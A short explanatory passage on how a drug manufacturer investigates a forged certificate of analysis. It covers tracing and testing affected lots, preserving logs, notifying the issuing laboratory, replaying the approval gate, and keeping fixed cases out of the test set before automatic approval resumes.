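Until the company knows the cause, it should search for every lot that could be affected. Suppose the laboratory that issued the drum's certificate also issued certificates for 40 other lots from three suppliers. Ten of those lots are still in the warehouse, and the factory has used the other 30. The company should hold and test the ten, then test the samples it kept from the 30, or the finished medicines where it kept no samples.

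The laboratory can confirm whether it issued the certificate, but its confirmation won't clear the other lots if the laboratory itself is under suspicion. The company should keep the original file and the logs unchanged. If somebody forged a real laboratory's certificate, the company should tell the laboratory, since other buyers may have received similar forgeries.

Staff can then run the certificate through the version of the gate that approved it and see what each layer returned. If a clerk skipped the outside check for lack of time, a new prompt won't solve the problem. If every layer worked as designed, the company has found a kind of fraud its gate can't catch, and it may need to run its own test for a claim it used to accept on paper.

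Developers can add the false certificate to the tuning material, but once they have used it to fix the gate, it no longer belongs in the test set. Someone else should make new test certificates with the same kind of fault. Automatic approval should resume only after the changed gate has passed the whole test again, because a rule that catches the new fraud might also have weakened an older check.
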